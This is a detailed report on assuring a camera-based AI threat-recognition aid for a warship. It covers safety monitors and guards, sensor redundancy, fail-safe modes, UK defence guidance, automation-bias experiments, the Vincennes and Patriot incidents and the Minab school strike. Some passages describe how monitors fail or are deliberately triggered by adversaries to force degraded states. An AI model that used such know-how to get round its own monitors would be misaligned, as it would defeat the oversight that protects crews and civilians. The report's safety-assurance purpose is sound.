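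A behaviour guard checks whether the model's results are possible. If a boat jumps 300 metres between two frames, or vanishes from the aid's list while the radar still tracks it, the guard can raise a warning. But it can't detect that the model has wrongly labelled an attacker's boat "fishing boat", because that result is possible. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly point out that an unstable model's output may swing widely after a tiny change in the image without leaving the permitted range.

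### When the aid abstains

The aid can decline to classify a boat when confidence is low, so its test score depends on whether those boats are counted. Suppose it abstains on 20 of 200 staged attacks and marks 176 of the other 180. It has marked 97.8 per cent of the attackers it classified, but only 88 per cent of all the attackers. A report that gives only the higher figure would leave out 20 of the 24 attackers the aid failed to mark.

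What happens to the other 20 depends on the display. If an unclassified boat has no outline, the officer can't distinguish it from one the aid has classified as harmless. A dashed outline would show her that the aid has detected the boat but can't classify it.

Abstention also moves work to the officer. About 100 boats a day approach the ship, so abstaining on 5 per cent gives her five more to check. On a hazy day the share might rise to 60 per cent, when her binoculars are also least useful. The sponsors therefore need to test how the rule performs in poor conditions as well as on average.

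### A second sensor and shared causes

The aid raises about 200 false alarms a season. Suppose the navy adds a radar that measures each marked boat's speed and course, and that the radar rejected 90 per cent of false alarms in its own trial. The number left depends on whether the two sensors make mistakes for separate reasons:

```
independent errors:                 200 × 0.10        =   20
half have a cause that defeats
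both sensors:                 100 + 100 × 0.10        =  110
```

Engineers call the second case common cause failure. The cause can be an ambiguous situation as well as a fault such as a lost power supply. For example, a fisherman racing home ahead of a storm may be heading towards the ship in a small, fast boat. The camera and radar readings are both correct, but neither sensor can measure his intentions. A third sensor that measured only speed or shape would also confirm the alert.

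The radar will reject some attackers too. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of those that the camera marks. The next table uses the earlier weights, in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the unrounded average of 199.8 false alarms a season:

| | Attackers marked, of 10 | False alarms | Precision | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% | 249 |
| With radar, independent errors | 8.55 | 20.0 | 30% | 164 |
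| With radar, half with a shared cause | 8.55 | 109.9 | 7% | 253 |

The radar almost triples the misses, from 0.5 to 1.45 a season. This is worthwhile if errors are independent, but with the shared cause, the ship is slightly worse off than with the camera alone. The navy can avoid most of this loss by not letting the radar delete alerts. An unconfirmed boat could keep its outline and lose only the alert tone.

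The navy could instead use a second sensor to reduce misses, by alerting the officer when either sensor finds a threat. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of two cameras that each find 85 per cent of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2 per cent of the time. However, the officer also receives the false alarms from both sensors.

Majority voting can reduce both kinds of error. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of objects would together detect 99.1 per cent. But they consider full independence unlikely and ask for evidence of how far the sensors' errors depend on each other. If every sensor misses one object in 20 because that kind of object is missing from all the training data, the sensors together can't detect more than 95 per cent.

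The ship's sponsors can measure much of this dependence. The radar's 90 per cent rejection rate came from its own trial, so they should measure it again on the camera's false alarms. Two weeks of service would produce about 28 of these. The radar should confirm about three if errors are independent and about 15 if half have a shared cause, which is enough of a difference to tell the two cases apart. Measuring how many attackers the radar rejects would still require staged approaches.

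### Limits, override and fallback

Limits on what the aid can do are often the easiest to verify. If no cable or data link connects the aid to the gun, an inspector can confirm that the aid can't fire it, whatever the model outputs. Limits on where and when the aid can run are weaker because they depend on other information. For example, a lock that disables the aid outside the approved port relies on the ship's position, which an enemy can falsify by interfering with satellite navigation.

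Manual override has to work in both directions. The officer should be able to dismiss a mark on a boat she recognises and add one to a boat that the aid has missed. For an automatic gun, the override also has to reach the weapon in time, even if the aid's computer has frozen. A "cancel" button that runs on that same computer would share its failure. (Whether the officer would notice the error and press the button is a question about people.)

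A fallback needs people and equipment to be ready before the aid fails. Suppose the aid has replaced two lookouts, and it takes ten minutes to bring them on deck when fog arrives. A 30-knot boat three kilometres away could reach the ship in just over three minutes. The navy would have to call the lookouts when visibility starts to fall, or keep them on deck and accept that the aid saves no staff.

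### Failing safe when an attack may be under way

Many machines can stop when a monitor detects trouble. Bloomfield and colleagues list stopping as one possible recovery action, along with correcting the course, continuing with reduced speed or capability, and returning to the starting point. A delivery robot is usually safe if it halts in fog, but turning off a warship's warning system in fog leaves the crew unprotected if an attacker is using the fog as cover.

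JSP 936 calls for careful consideration of whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (continue in some form) when an adversary might push it outside its ODD. For the ship's aid, a simple calculation supports continuing. Suppose the image monitor raises a warning during 1 per cent of harmless approaches, because of spray or glare, and during 30 per cent of attacks, because some attackers dazzle the camera. A warning then multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. This raises the probability that the approaching boat is hostile from 0.1 to about 2.9 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent threshold for alerting the officer. If the aid switched itself off in response to the warning, it would fail to alert her when it should.

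A reduced mode could keep the outlines, remove the threat labels, warn that recognition is unreliable and call for lookouts. Suppose that in fog the aid still finds 60 per cent of attackers and lookouts find 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they find 88 per cent. If the fog hides the same boats from both, they may find only 70 per cent, and the officer must also deal with extra false alarms. The sponsors would have to test the reduced mode as carefully as the normal one.

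The case for continuing is much weaker for an automatic gun, because a wrong result could kill a harmless crew before anyone checks it. When recognition becomes unreliable, the system can stop the gun from firing automatically while still giving the officer the information she needs to order fire. This could slow the ship's defence, so the navy needs to decide in advance whether it can accept the delay.

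An enemy may trigger the monitor on purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues describe inputs designed to push a confidence value out of range and force a system into a degraded state. On the ship, a reduced mode limits what the enemy gains, and the enemy may lose surprise because of the warning. But if the enemy can trigger the monitor 20 times a day without risk, the crew may start to ignore or disable it.

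### The safety-monitor argument

Bloomfield and colleagues' template shows how to put monitors into an assurance case. It has a claim about the sensor, a claim about the guards and a claim about recovery. A fourth, called a side claim, justifies the step from those results to the claim at the top. With invented figures, the ship's version might be:

```
TOP CLAIM    The aid, its monitors and the lookouts together
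|            miss no more than 6% of attacking boats
|
+-- SENSOR       Inside the ODD, the aid misses at most 5%
|
+-- GUARDS       The monitors detect at least 95% of
|                departures from the ODD, in time to act
|
+-- RECOVERY     After a warning, the aid and lookouts
|                together miss at most 12%
|
+-- SIDE CLAIM   These results are enough for the top claim
```

Most of the difficulty is in the side claim. Suppose a tenth of attacks happen outside the ODD, where the aid alone misses 40 per cent of boats, and the navy calls lookouts only after a warning:

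```
no monitors:     0.9 × 5%  +  0.1 × 40%                        =  8.5%
95% detected:    0.9 × 5%  +  0.1 × (0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 40%)  =  5.8%
50% detected:    0.9 × 5%  +  0.1 × (0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × 40%)  =  7.1%
```

The top claim holds in the second line but not the third. Detection might drop to 50 per cent if the fog monitor and the model used the same camera, because salt on the lens could obscure the view of both. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore call for an analysis of how well the design separates the sensor from its guards, and suggest running the guards on a different computer with different input data.

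Even good monitors do not prevent the 4.5 percentage points of misses that occur inside the ODD, where conditions do not trigger a warning. The result also depends on attackers not choosing their weather. If they all wait for fog, the miss rate is 40 per cent without monitors and 13.4 per cent with them. The 6 per cent claim is then false, although monitors prevent far more misses than in the average case.

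The template records such doubts as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Its examples include guards that respond too slowly, tests that do not cover the whole permitted region, and guards that intervene too readily and make the wider system unsafe. The sponsors must then answer each defeater with evidence, change the design, or narrow the claim.

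In the worked example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep AI out of the guards and the recovery functions, because those parts need more assurance than the sensor and engineers know how to assure conventional software. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), if a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is only about even. If engineers understand the design well enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no relevant faults, the same record can support an expectation of about 10,000 failure-free hours. A simple visibility alarm might meet that condition, but a neural network may not, since nobody understands its workings that well.

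Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is often hard to build a guard that doesn't itself need AI to perceive the surroundings. A conventional device can measure fog or speed and detect a frozen picture, but it can't check whether a boat is a local fishing skiff. For that, the sponsors must either partly trust a second AI model or leave the judgement to the officer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering the guards, with simpler systems checking any guard that uses AI.

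### Advice from military aviation

UK military aviation has adopted similar advice. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice dated 10 October 2025, applies to safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, and to military air traffic management equipment. The notice is guidance and does not cover a camera aid on a warship, although the authority says the principles may be useful elsewhere.

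For early applications, the notice recommends models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined ODD. According to a report for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, assurance for a model that keeps learning in service must show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is infeasible in most cases. On the ship, an aid that learned from the officer's dismissals might gradually stop marking a type of boat that she had often and correctly dismissed, and tests from before the voyage would no longer describe the aid's behaviour.

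The notice also suggests using safety monitors built with traditional techniques to keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. It says systems that adapt in use on uncrewed aircraft that don't need certification may require "safety net" designs, manual overrides, kill switches or restrictions on operation. A kill switch suits a small drone over empty ground better than a ship's only warning system, for the reasons given earlier about stopping during an attack.

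The broadest recommendation is to make the AI less critical as far as practicable, so that less depends on its being right. The ship's designers could do this by keeping the lookouts and using the aid only to direct attention. If the navy later removed the lookouts to save money, the AI would become more critical without any change to its software. The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions, and wants designers to acknowledge and mitigate the possibility of anomalous behaviour.

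### Requirements that tighten as human involvement falls

The closest published naval work is a conference talk of 14 April 2026 by Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) sets out an approach for cameras and similar optical sensors at sea. The approach follows AMLAS and tightens the assurance requirements as a system moves from a human in the loop to a human on the loop and beyond. It includes health monitoring, fault-tolerant operation and watchdog timers like the one for frozen video.

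Murali uses STPA to find hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF to find hazards from use in unsuitable conditions. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, comes from the car industry and covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The two methods overlap, since STPA also finds hazards without a malfunction, such as the blank screen in fog. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) had already combined SOTIF with AMLAS in a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake. The public summary of Murali's talk contains no thresholds or test results, so it supports the choice of methods but not a claim that they make a naval system safe.

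The principle that requirements should tighten is sound, and Thales (2025) likewise describes operation without real-time human supervision as usually confined to "tightly bounded, pre-approved scenarios". On the ship, the aid raises 200 false alarms a season, and the officer now stands between each of them and any use of force. Suppose the navy wants to connect the aid to the gun and accepts at most one attack on a harmless boat in ten seasons. That means no more than 0.1 false alarms a season may reach the gun. With independent checks that each reject 90 per cent of false alarms and confirm 90 per cent of attackers:

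| Independent checks | False alarms left | Attackers still marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 95% |
| 1 | 20 | 86% |
| 2 | 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 62% |

The navy would need four checks, and the gun would then fail to fire on nearly four attackers in ten. If even one false alarm in 100 had a cause that every check missed, the gun would still fire on two harmless boats a season, however many checks the navy added. JSP 936 allows for this outcome by stating that some applications of AI will present too much assurance risk and that teams must not adopt AI in those cases.

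## The people who use the alerts

As long as the watch officer stands between the ship's aid and any use of force, the assurance case relies on her to reject false alarms and notice attackers that the aid misses. If the sponsors say only that "a human checks every alert", that provides little assurance unless she has enough time, information that doesn't come from the aid, the skill to judge that information, the authority to disagree and a workable alternative.

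### What a human check requires

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. A 30-knot boat covers the distance from 3,000 to 1,000 metres in about 130 seconds. With invented timings, the officer might spend them like this:

```
notice the tone and read the screen     10 s
find the boat with binoculars           20 s
check its radar track                   15 s
hail it twice and wait for answers      60 s
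decide and give an order                15 s

-----

120 s
```

She has ten seconds to spare. If haze delays the alert until the boat is at 2,000 metres, she has 65 seconds and must skip a step, most likely the hails, which are her best way to tell a fisherman from an attacker. A second boat would also force her to skip a step.

The information she uses has to be independent of the aid. If she checks an outline by looking more closely at the same camera picture, the haze that caused the model's error may well mislead her too. Binoculars, the radio and her knowledge of what is normal in the port are better sources. But she still looks through the binoculars after reading the word "threat", which may affect what she sees.

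An officer who has spent a year responding to outlines may have become worse at picking out boats unaided, because skill fades without practice. The sponsors should therefore test her without the aid at the start and end of a deployment.

An operator may have formal authority to disagree with a threat-recognition aid but find it hard to use. If she dismisses an alert about a boat that then attacks, the log will show that the aid warned her, but she can say she followed the system if she points a gun at a fisherman because the aid marked him as a threat. A captain can reduce the pressure to follow the aid by examining wrongly accepted alerts as closely as wrongly dismissed ones.

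An officer who doubts an alert needs options between firing and waiting, such as sending a lookout to the rail or moving the ship. A screen that offers only "confirm" and "dismiss" leaves those options out.

The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 makes part of this compulsory. Teams must analyse how they divide functions between humans and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy, partly to prevent an "accountability gap" by keeping humans accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. A team could satisfy the wording with a table that assigns "check alert" to the officer, without using the timings above to show whether she can do it.

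### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. On the ship, it could lead the officer to treat a fisherman as an attacker because the system has outlined his boat, or to overlook a boat because the system has not outlined it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had eighty students fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an aid that announced important events and gave instructions. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

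Those figures don't show that an aid makes a watch worse overall. Suppose the same rates held at sea and the officer handled every correct alert properly. Without the aid, she would miss 3 per cent of ten attackers a season, or 0.3. With it, she would miss 41 per cent of the 0.5 attackers that the aid fails to mark, or about 0.2, which is slightly better despite strong automation bias. But if disguises raised the aid's misses to four in ten, she would miss about 1.6 attackers a season, so automation bias does most damage when an enemy knows how to get past the model.

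*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes two experiments with a task closer to threat recognition. More than 500 civilians judged whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants had good reason to feel unsure, because they had seen the targets only briefly and could not look again, whereas the officer can check with her binoculars.

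Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment of this kind, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, people's confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected whether they changed their answer.

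A one-hour introduction to AI could lead cautious naval officers to trust it too readily. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random.

More thorough education may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Doctors who received only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent. The errors still affected doctors who had taken the course, but the trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it.

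Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and used a false engine-fire message that the other instruments contradicted. All the pilots who received the message shut down the engine, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. It is therefore reasonable to expect automation bias aboard the ship, but its rate there cannot be estimated from these studies. Students and online volunteers risk nothing, know little about the task and use the machine for the first time that day, whereas a watch officer has practised, works with other people and may die if she is wrong. The sponsors have to measure the rate with their own officers.

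### When most alerts are false

False alarms can cause the opposite failure, in which the officer stops responding. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms. When only a quarter of the alarms were true, these students ignored about three-quarters of them, including some true ones.

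Suppose the watch officer behaved this way with the aid, whose alerts are real only 4.5 per cent of the time. Compare it with a less sensitive setting that marks 80 per cent of attackers and only one harmless boat in 1,000:

| | Attackers marked, of 10 | False alarms | Precision | Attackers whose alert she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present setting | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% | 0.4 |
| Less sensitive setting | 8 | 10 | 44% | 3.6 |

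The present setting finds more attackers in a model test, but this officer would act on about eight times as many real alerts at the less sensitive setting. The calculation extrapolates well below the range the experiment tested. It also exaggerates the problem for a quiet ship, where the aid sounds only about two tones a day and an officer afraid of attack has good reason to look. In a port with ten times the traffic, the same aid would interrupt her about 20 times a day, and her patience would matter much more.

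Nobody can tell from the log when she has stopped looking. Over ten days the aid raises about 20 false alarms, and there is about a 39 per cent chance that it raises no true alert. If it raises none, an officer who dismissed every alert without looking would have a perfect record. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in what they accept. That could identify an officer who dismisses alerts within a second, but not one who habitually waits ten seconds before dismissing them.

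Staged alerts are a better check. Airport security staff already see images of fictional weapons among real X-ray pictures. If the navy added one staged attack a day, the share of alerts that call for action would rise from 4.5 to about 35 per cent, and supervisors would learn how often the operator responds. She might mistake a real attacker for the daily drill, so the navy would have to stage the attacks at unpredictable times and make her carry out every step short of force.

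### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and transmitting a code they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

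Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets. They hit a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The UK's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Neither Aegis nor Patriot used modern machine learning, so these cases are evidence about people and displays, not neural networks.

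| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Tracked the airliner correctly | Classified a friendly jet as a missile; the jet's identification equipment had probably failed |
| Display | Altitude appeared in a small separate readout, with no indication of climb or descent | Left operators with little control over a largely automatic process |
| Training | Too little practice with conflicting reports under stress | Prepared operators to react fast to missiles and trust the software |
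| Procedure | An operator probably picked up the military code from another aircraft, on the ground | The battery lacked full communications, and the missile criteria were too broad |
| Human judgement | Crew reported a descent, and the captain accepted it | Crew accepted the classification and fired |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and blamed the false reports on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. That conclusion is fair for the radar but generous for the system as a whole, which includes the display. If officers need the altitude trend to tell an airliner from an attacking fighter, a display that makes them work it out during a gun battle has failed at threat recognition. Fogarty himself recommended showing altitude on the large screens.

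In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missile attacks and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each attack. Patriot's designers had prepared it for a heavy missile attack, where automatic reactions make more sense. The board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the Patriot crew had delayed firing.

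The two crews made opposite mistakes. People on the *Vincennes* gave reports that contradicted correct data, while the Patriot crew accepted an incorrect classification. An order to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Tornado's loss more likely. Both crews needed calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies.

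### The strike on the school in Minab

A more recent case involves AI, though nobody has yet publicly established how much AI contributed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

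The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. They said the main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures.

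US planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system classifies targets and recommends weapons, and that Anthropic's language model Claude ranks targets within it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

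The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026, and an official told The Straits Times that it was still under way, so there is no official public finding on AI's role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a published report by a UN-backed mission, which concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That conclusion concerns the attack's legality and does not establish what the software contributed.

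The anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. If staff relied on a check that the software did not perform, they misunderstood the tool, and no test of its accuracy would have revealed that mistake.

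In March, former officials told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that people were at fault because they had supplied Maven with old data. Their account is also consistent with over-reliance on AI. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently chose the school. It is also unknown whether Maven raised the site's priority, who approved it, how long that person looked at it and what they saw.

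The military says that humans made the decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

Critics doubt that human approval of the strikes means much at such speed, though most don't dispute that a person gave it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said that work on target lists that used to take staff hours took minutes in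 the run-up to this campaign. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The pace alone doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, which 21 people could do in 24 hours, or fewer people if they started earlier. At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours in total. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many people reviewed the targets, for how long and with what information.

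Of these, the information may matter most. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information, and no comparison of old and new satellite photographs, would have had little reason to doubt the target. Extra reviewers add little if they all read the same old database entry, just as a second sensor adds little when one cause misleads both. More time would have helped at Minab only if somebody had used it to check other sources. The military also had specialists in reducing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping civilian surroundings, but the officials cited in Zee News said none of them reviewed the site.

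Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. This could catch another outdated entry, but it could also give staff more reason to assume that the software has checked everything. Before relying on it, the military could plant known errors in old target files, including sites that have changed use, and count how many the software and its users find separately and together.

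### Testing the officer and the aid together

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, asked suppliers for something similar, a system to evaluate AI models. Peck, writing for Military Times, quotes the request, which says tests must show "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The unit also wants experts to assess workload and usability, and wants the tests to simulate stress and failing networks. The request contains no test results, but the ship's sponsors need the same three-way comparison.

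The assurance case shouldn't rest on the assumption that an officer working with the AI will outperform either one alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people make a decision, which describes the officer's job fairly well.

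To run the comparison, the sponsors first have to define what the aid does "alone", since it can't judge intent. One rule would be that the ship challenges every boat the aid marks. An invented trial of 100 staged attacks might then give these numbers of boats challenged in time:

| | 90 attacks the aid marks | 10 attacks it misses | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Aid alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
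| Officer with aid | 87 | 2 | 89 |

The final column supports giving her the aid, but the middle column shows that she now misses six boats she would have spotted without it. If an enemy learns to evade the camera and the rates within each column stay the same, the officer does better alone once the aid misses more than about 22 per cent of attackers. The sponsors also need the same comparison for harmless boats, because a team that challenges more attackers may threaten more fishermen. The officer should clearly outperform the aid there, since she can talk to the fishermen.

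She noticed two of the ten boats the aid missed, which is too small a sample to support much. The confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 6 to 51 per cent, even if every result is independent. The sponsors could stage many more misses, but officers who see the aid fail every few minutes will stop trusting it, and they will appear more vigilant in the trial than they would be at sea. A better design uses many officers, each standing a long watch in which the aid works well and then misses one boat. Sixty officers would give 60 independent results on the failure that matters most.

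Each officer should also do the task without the aid, and half should start without it so that practice doesn't favour one condition. The trial should include busy periods, a second emergency and the last hour of a watch. A questionnaire can measure workload, but a simple extra task, such as answering a routine radio call, also shows how much attention the officer has left. If the aid saves her from scanning the water but makes her slower to answer the radio, it may have shifted her workload rather than reduced it.

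### Display, explanations and training

The results should guide changes to the screen. Larwood and colleagues propose listing each point where a person and an AI exchange information and asking how the exchange could go wrong. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may ignore the AI's recommendations from then on (disuse) or follow them without understanding them (misuse). They report no experiment, but their method is easy to apply to the ship, where an outline that flickers between threat and non-threat could produce either response.

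A common proposal is to have the aid explain its alerts, for instance with the words "fast, closing, no fishing gear visible". The Ministry of Defence recommends transparency and explainability so that users can understand the system's behaviour. However, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The example above is useful because the officer can check each item through her binoculars, whereas a highlighted patch of hull would give her nothing to check.

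Another approach makes people think before they see the system's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked the most effective ones least. The officer won't always have time for this extra step. The display could sound the tone and outline the boat at once, but hold back the threat label until she has looked, unless the boat is already close. The sponsors would have to test whether the delay makes officers miss more attackers than it helps them catch.

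Training has to cover how the aid fails as well as how to operate it. JSP 936 calls it essential to include unusual cases that stress the human-machine team and force it back to older ways of working. In the sea trial described earlier, the aid marked 194 of 200 boats but only four of the ten that came out of a low sun. An officer who knows only the overall rate of 97 per cent will trust the aid far too much when the sun is low. Trainers can show her the aid missing boats in those conditions, then ask her to estimate how many of the next ten it will mark. If she still answers nine or ten, the training hasn't worked. Repeating the exercise in clear weather shows whether she has become too suspicious of the aid. Her trust is well calibrated if both estimates are roughly right.

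The directive calls training "critical", but says only that the analysis of training needs "should" consider calibrated trust. It does require users to be involved in developing and testing the system, including tests after developers retrain the AI. These later tests matter because a new version may handle low sun well but start missing wooden boats, which would make a user's experience with the old version a bad guide.

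The Ministry of Defence's definition of "users" also includes people who come into contact with the system or are affected by it. The fishermen are therefore users of the ship's aid, and the team must identify their needs. The sponsors could ask them which radio channels they listen to, which languages they speak and why a boat might run straight at a warship. Their answers would improve the hails, and the officer's judgement depends more on the hails than on anything the camera shows.

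## Who accepts the risk, and what happens when the system changes

Before the watch officer hails a boat, other people have decided that her ship may use the aid. An assurance case should name these people and record what each one checked, because many offices can approve a decision without anyone reading the evidence closely.

### The UK approval chain

Suppose a company offers the aid to the Royal Navy. Under JSP 936, a project team must first assess the ethical risk, and repeat the assessment if the project changes in a way that affects it. The Senior Responsible Owner, who answers for the whole project, must tell the navy's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) about any AI project of medium or high risk. The Ministry of Defence uses a five-level rating to determine who has to approve the project:

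| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

(The directive leaves unclear how "medium or high" fits these five ratings, so a team with a "moderate" project would do well to tell the RAISO anyway.)

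The rating reflects the risk that remains if all the controls are in place and work as intended, so a project can go to too low a level for approval. Suppose the team rates the aid's risk as severe without lookouts and moderate with them. Under the moderate rating, the navy can approve the aid internally. If a captain who is short of sailors later takes the lookouts off watch, the ship is running a severe risk that no senior official has seen. When a rating depends on one control that people can easily remove, the sponsors should report both ratings and seek approval at the higher level.

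Seventeen defence organisations have a RAISO, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the first year of these posts. RAISOs set up processes, delegate to experts, oversee training and submit annual statements, but they do not develop, test or certify AI systems. A RAISO's statement that the navy governs AI properly is therefore no evidence that the aid recognises boats.

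The risk owner has to accept the remaining risk, and may rely on the project team, which may in turn rely on the supplier's tests. To guard against this chain of reliance, each person who signs the assurance case could list the evidence they read, such as the trial report that records the six boats the aid missed when the sun was low.

The UK Ministry of Defence's report describes the ministry's adoption of responsible AI as at "a formative stage". Every RAISO named the shortage of qualified staff as a challenge, and the report calls it the most significant one. The report also concludes that governance matches the amount of AI in use. It is based on statements RAISOs wrote about their own organisations, so the weaknesses they admit are more convincing than the favourable conclusion about governance.

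### Safe to operate, and operated safely

The Royal Navy divides a safety case into two parts, "safe to operate" and "operate safely". *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) explains them using the example of a handgun. Design, calibration and maintenance certificates show that the gun is safe to operate. The soldier's training and qualification show that he can operate it safely, which includes judging when to pull the trigger.

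For the ship's aid, the equipment half would cover the camera, model and display, and the other half would cover the watch officer. The two are harder to separate than they are for a handgun, because the officer has learned when to doubt one particular version of the model. If the supplier changes the model, she needs to learn when to doubt the new version, even if the equipment has a new certificate. If one office renews certificates and another keeps training records, both could have complete records while she still relies on what she learned about the old version.

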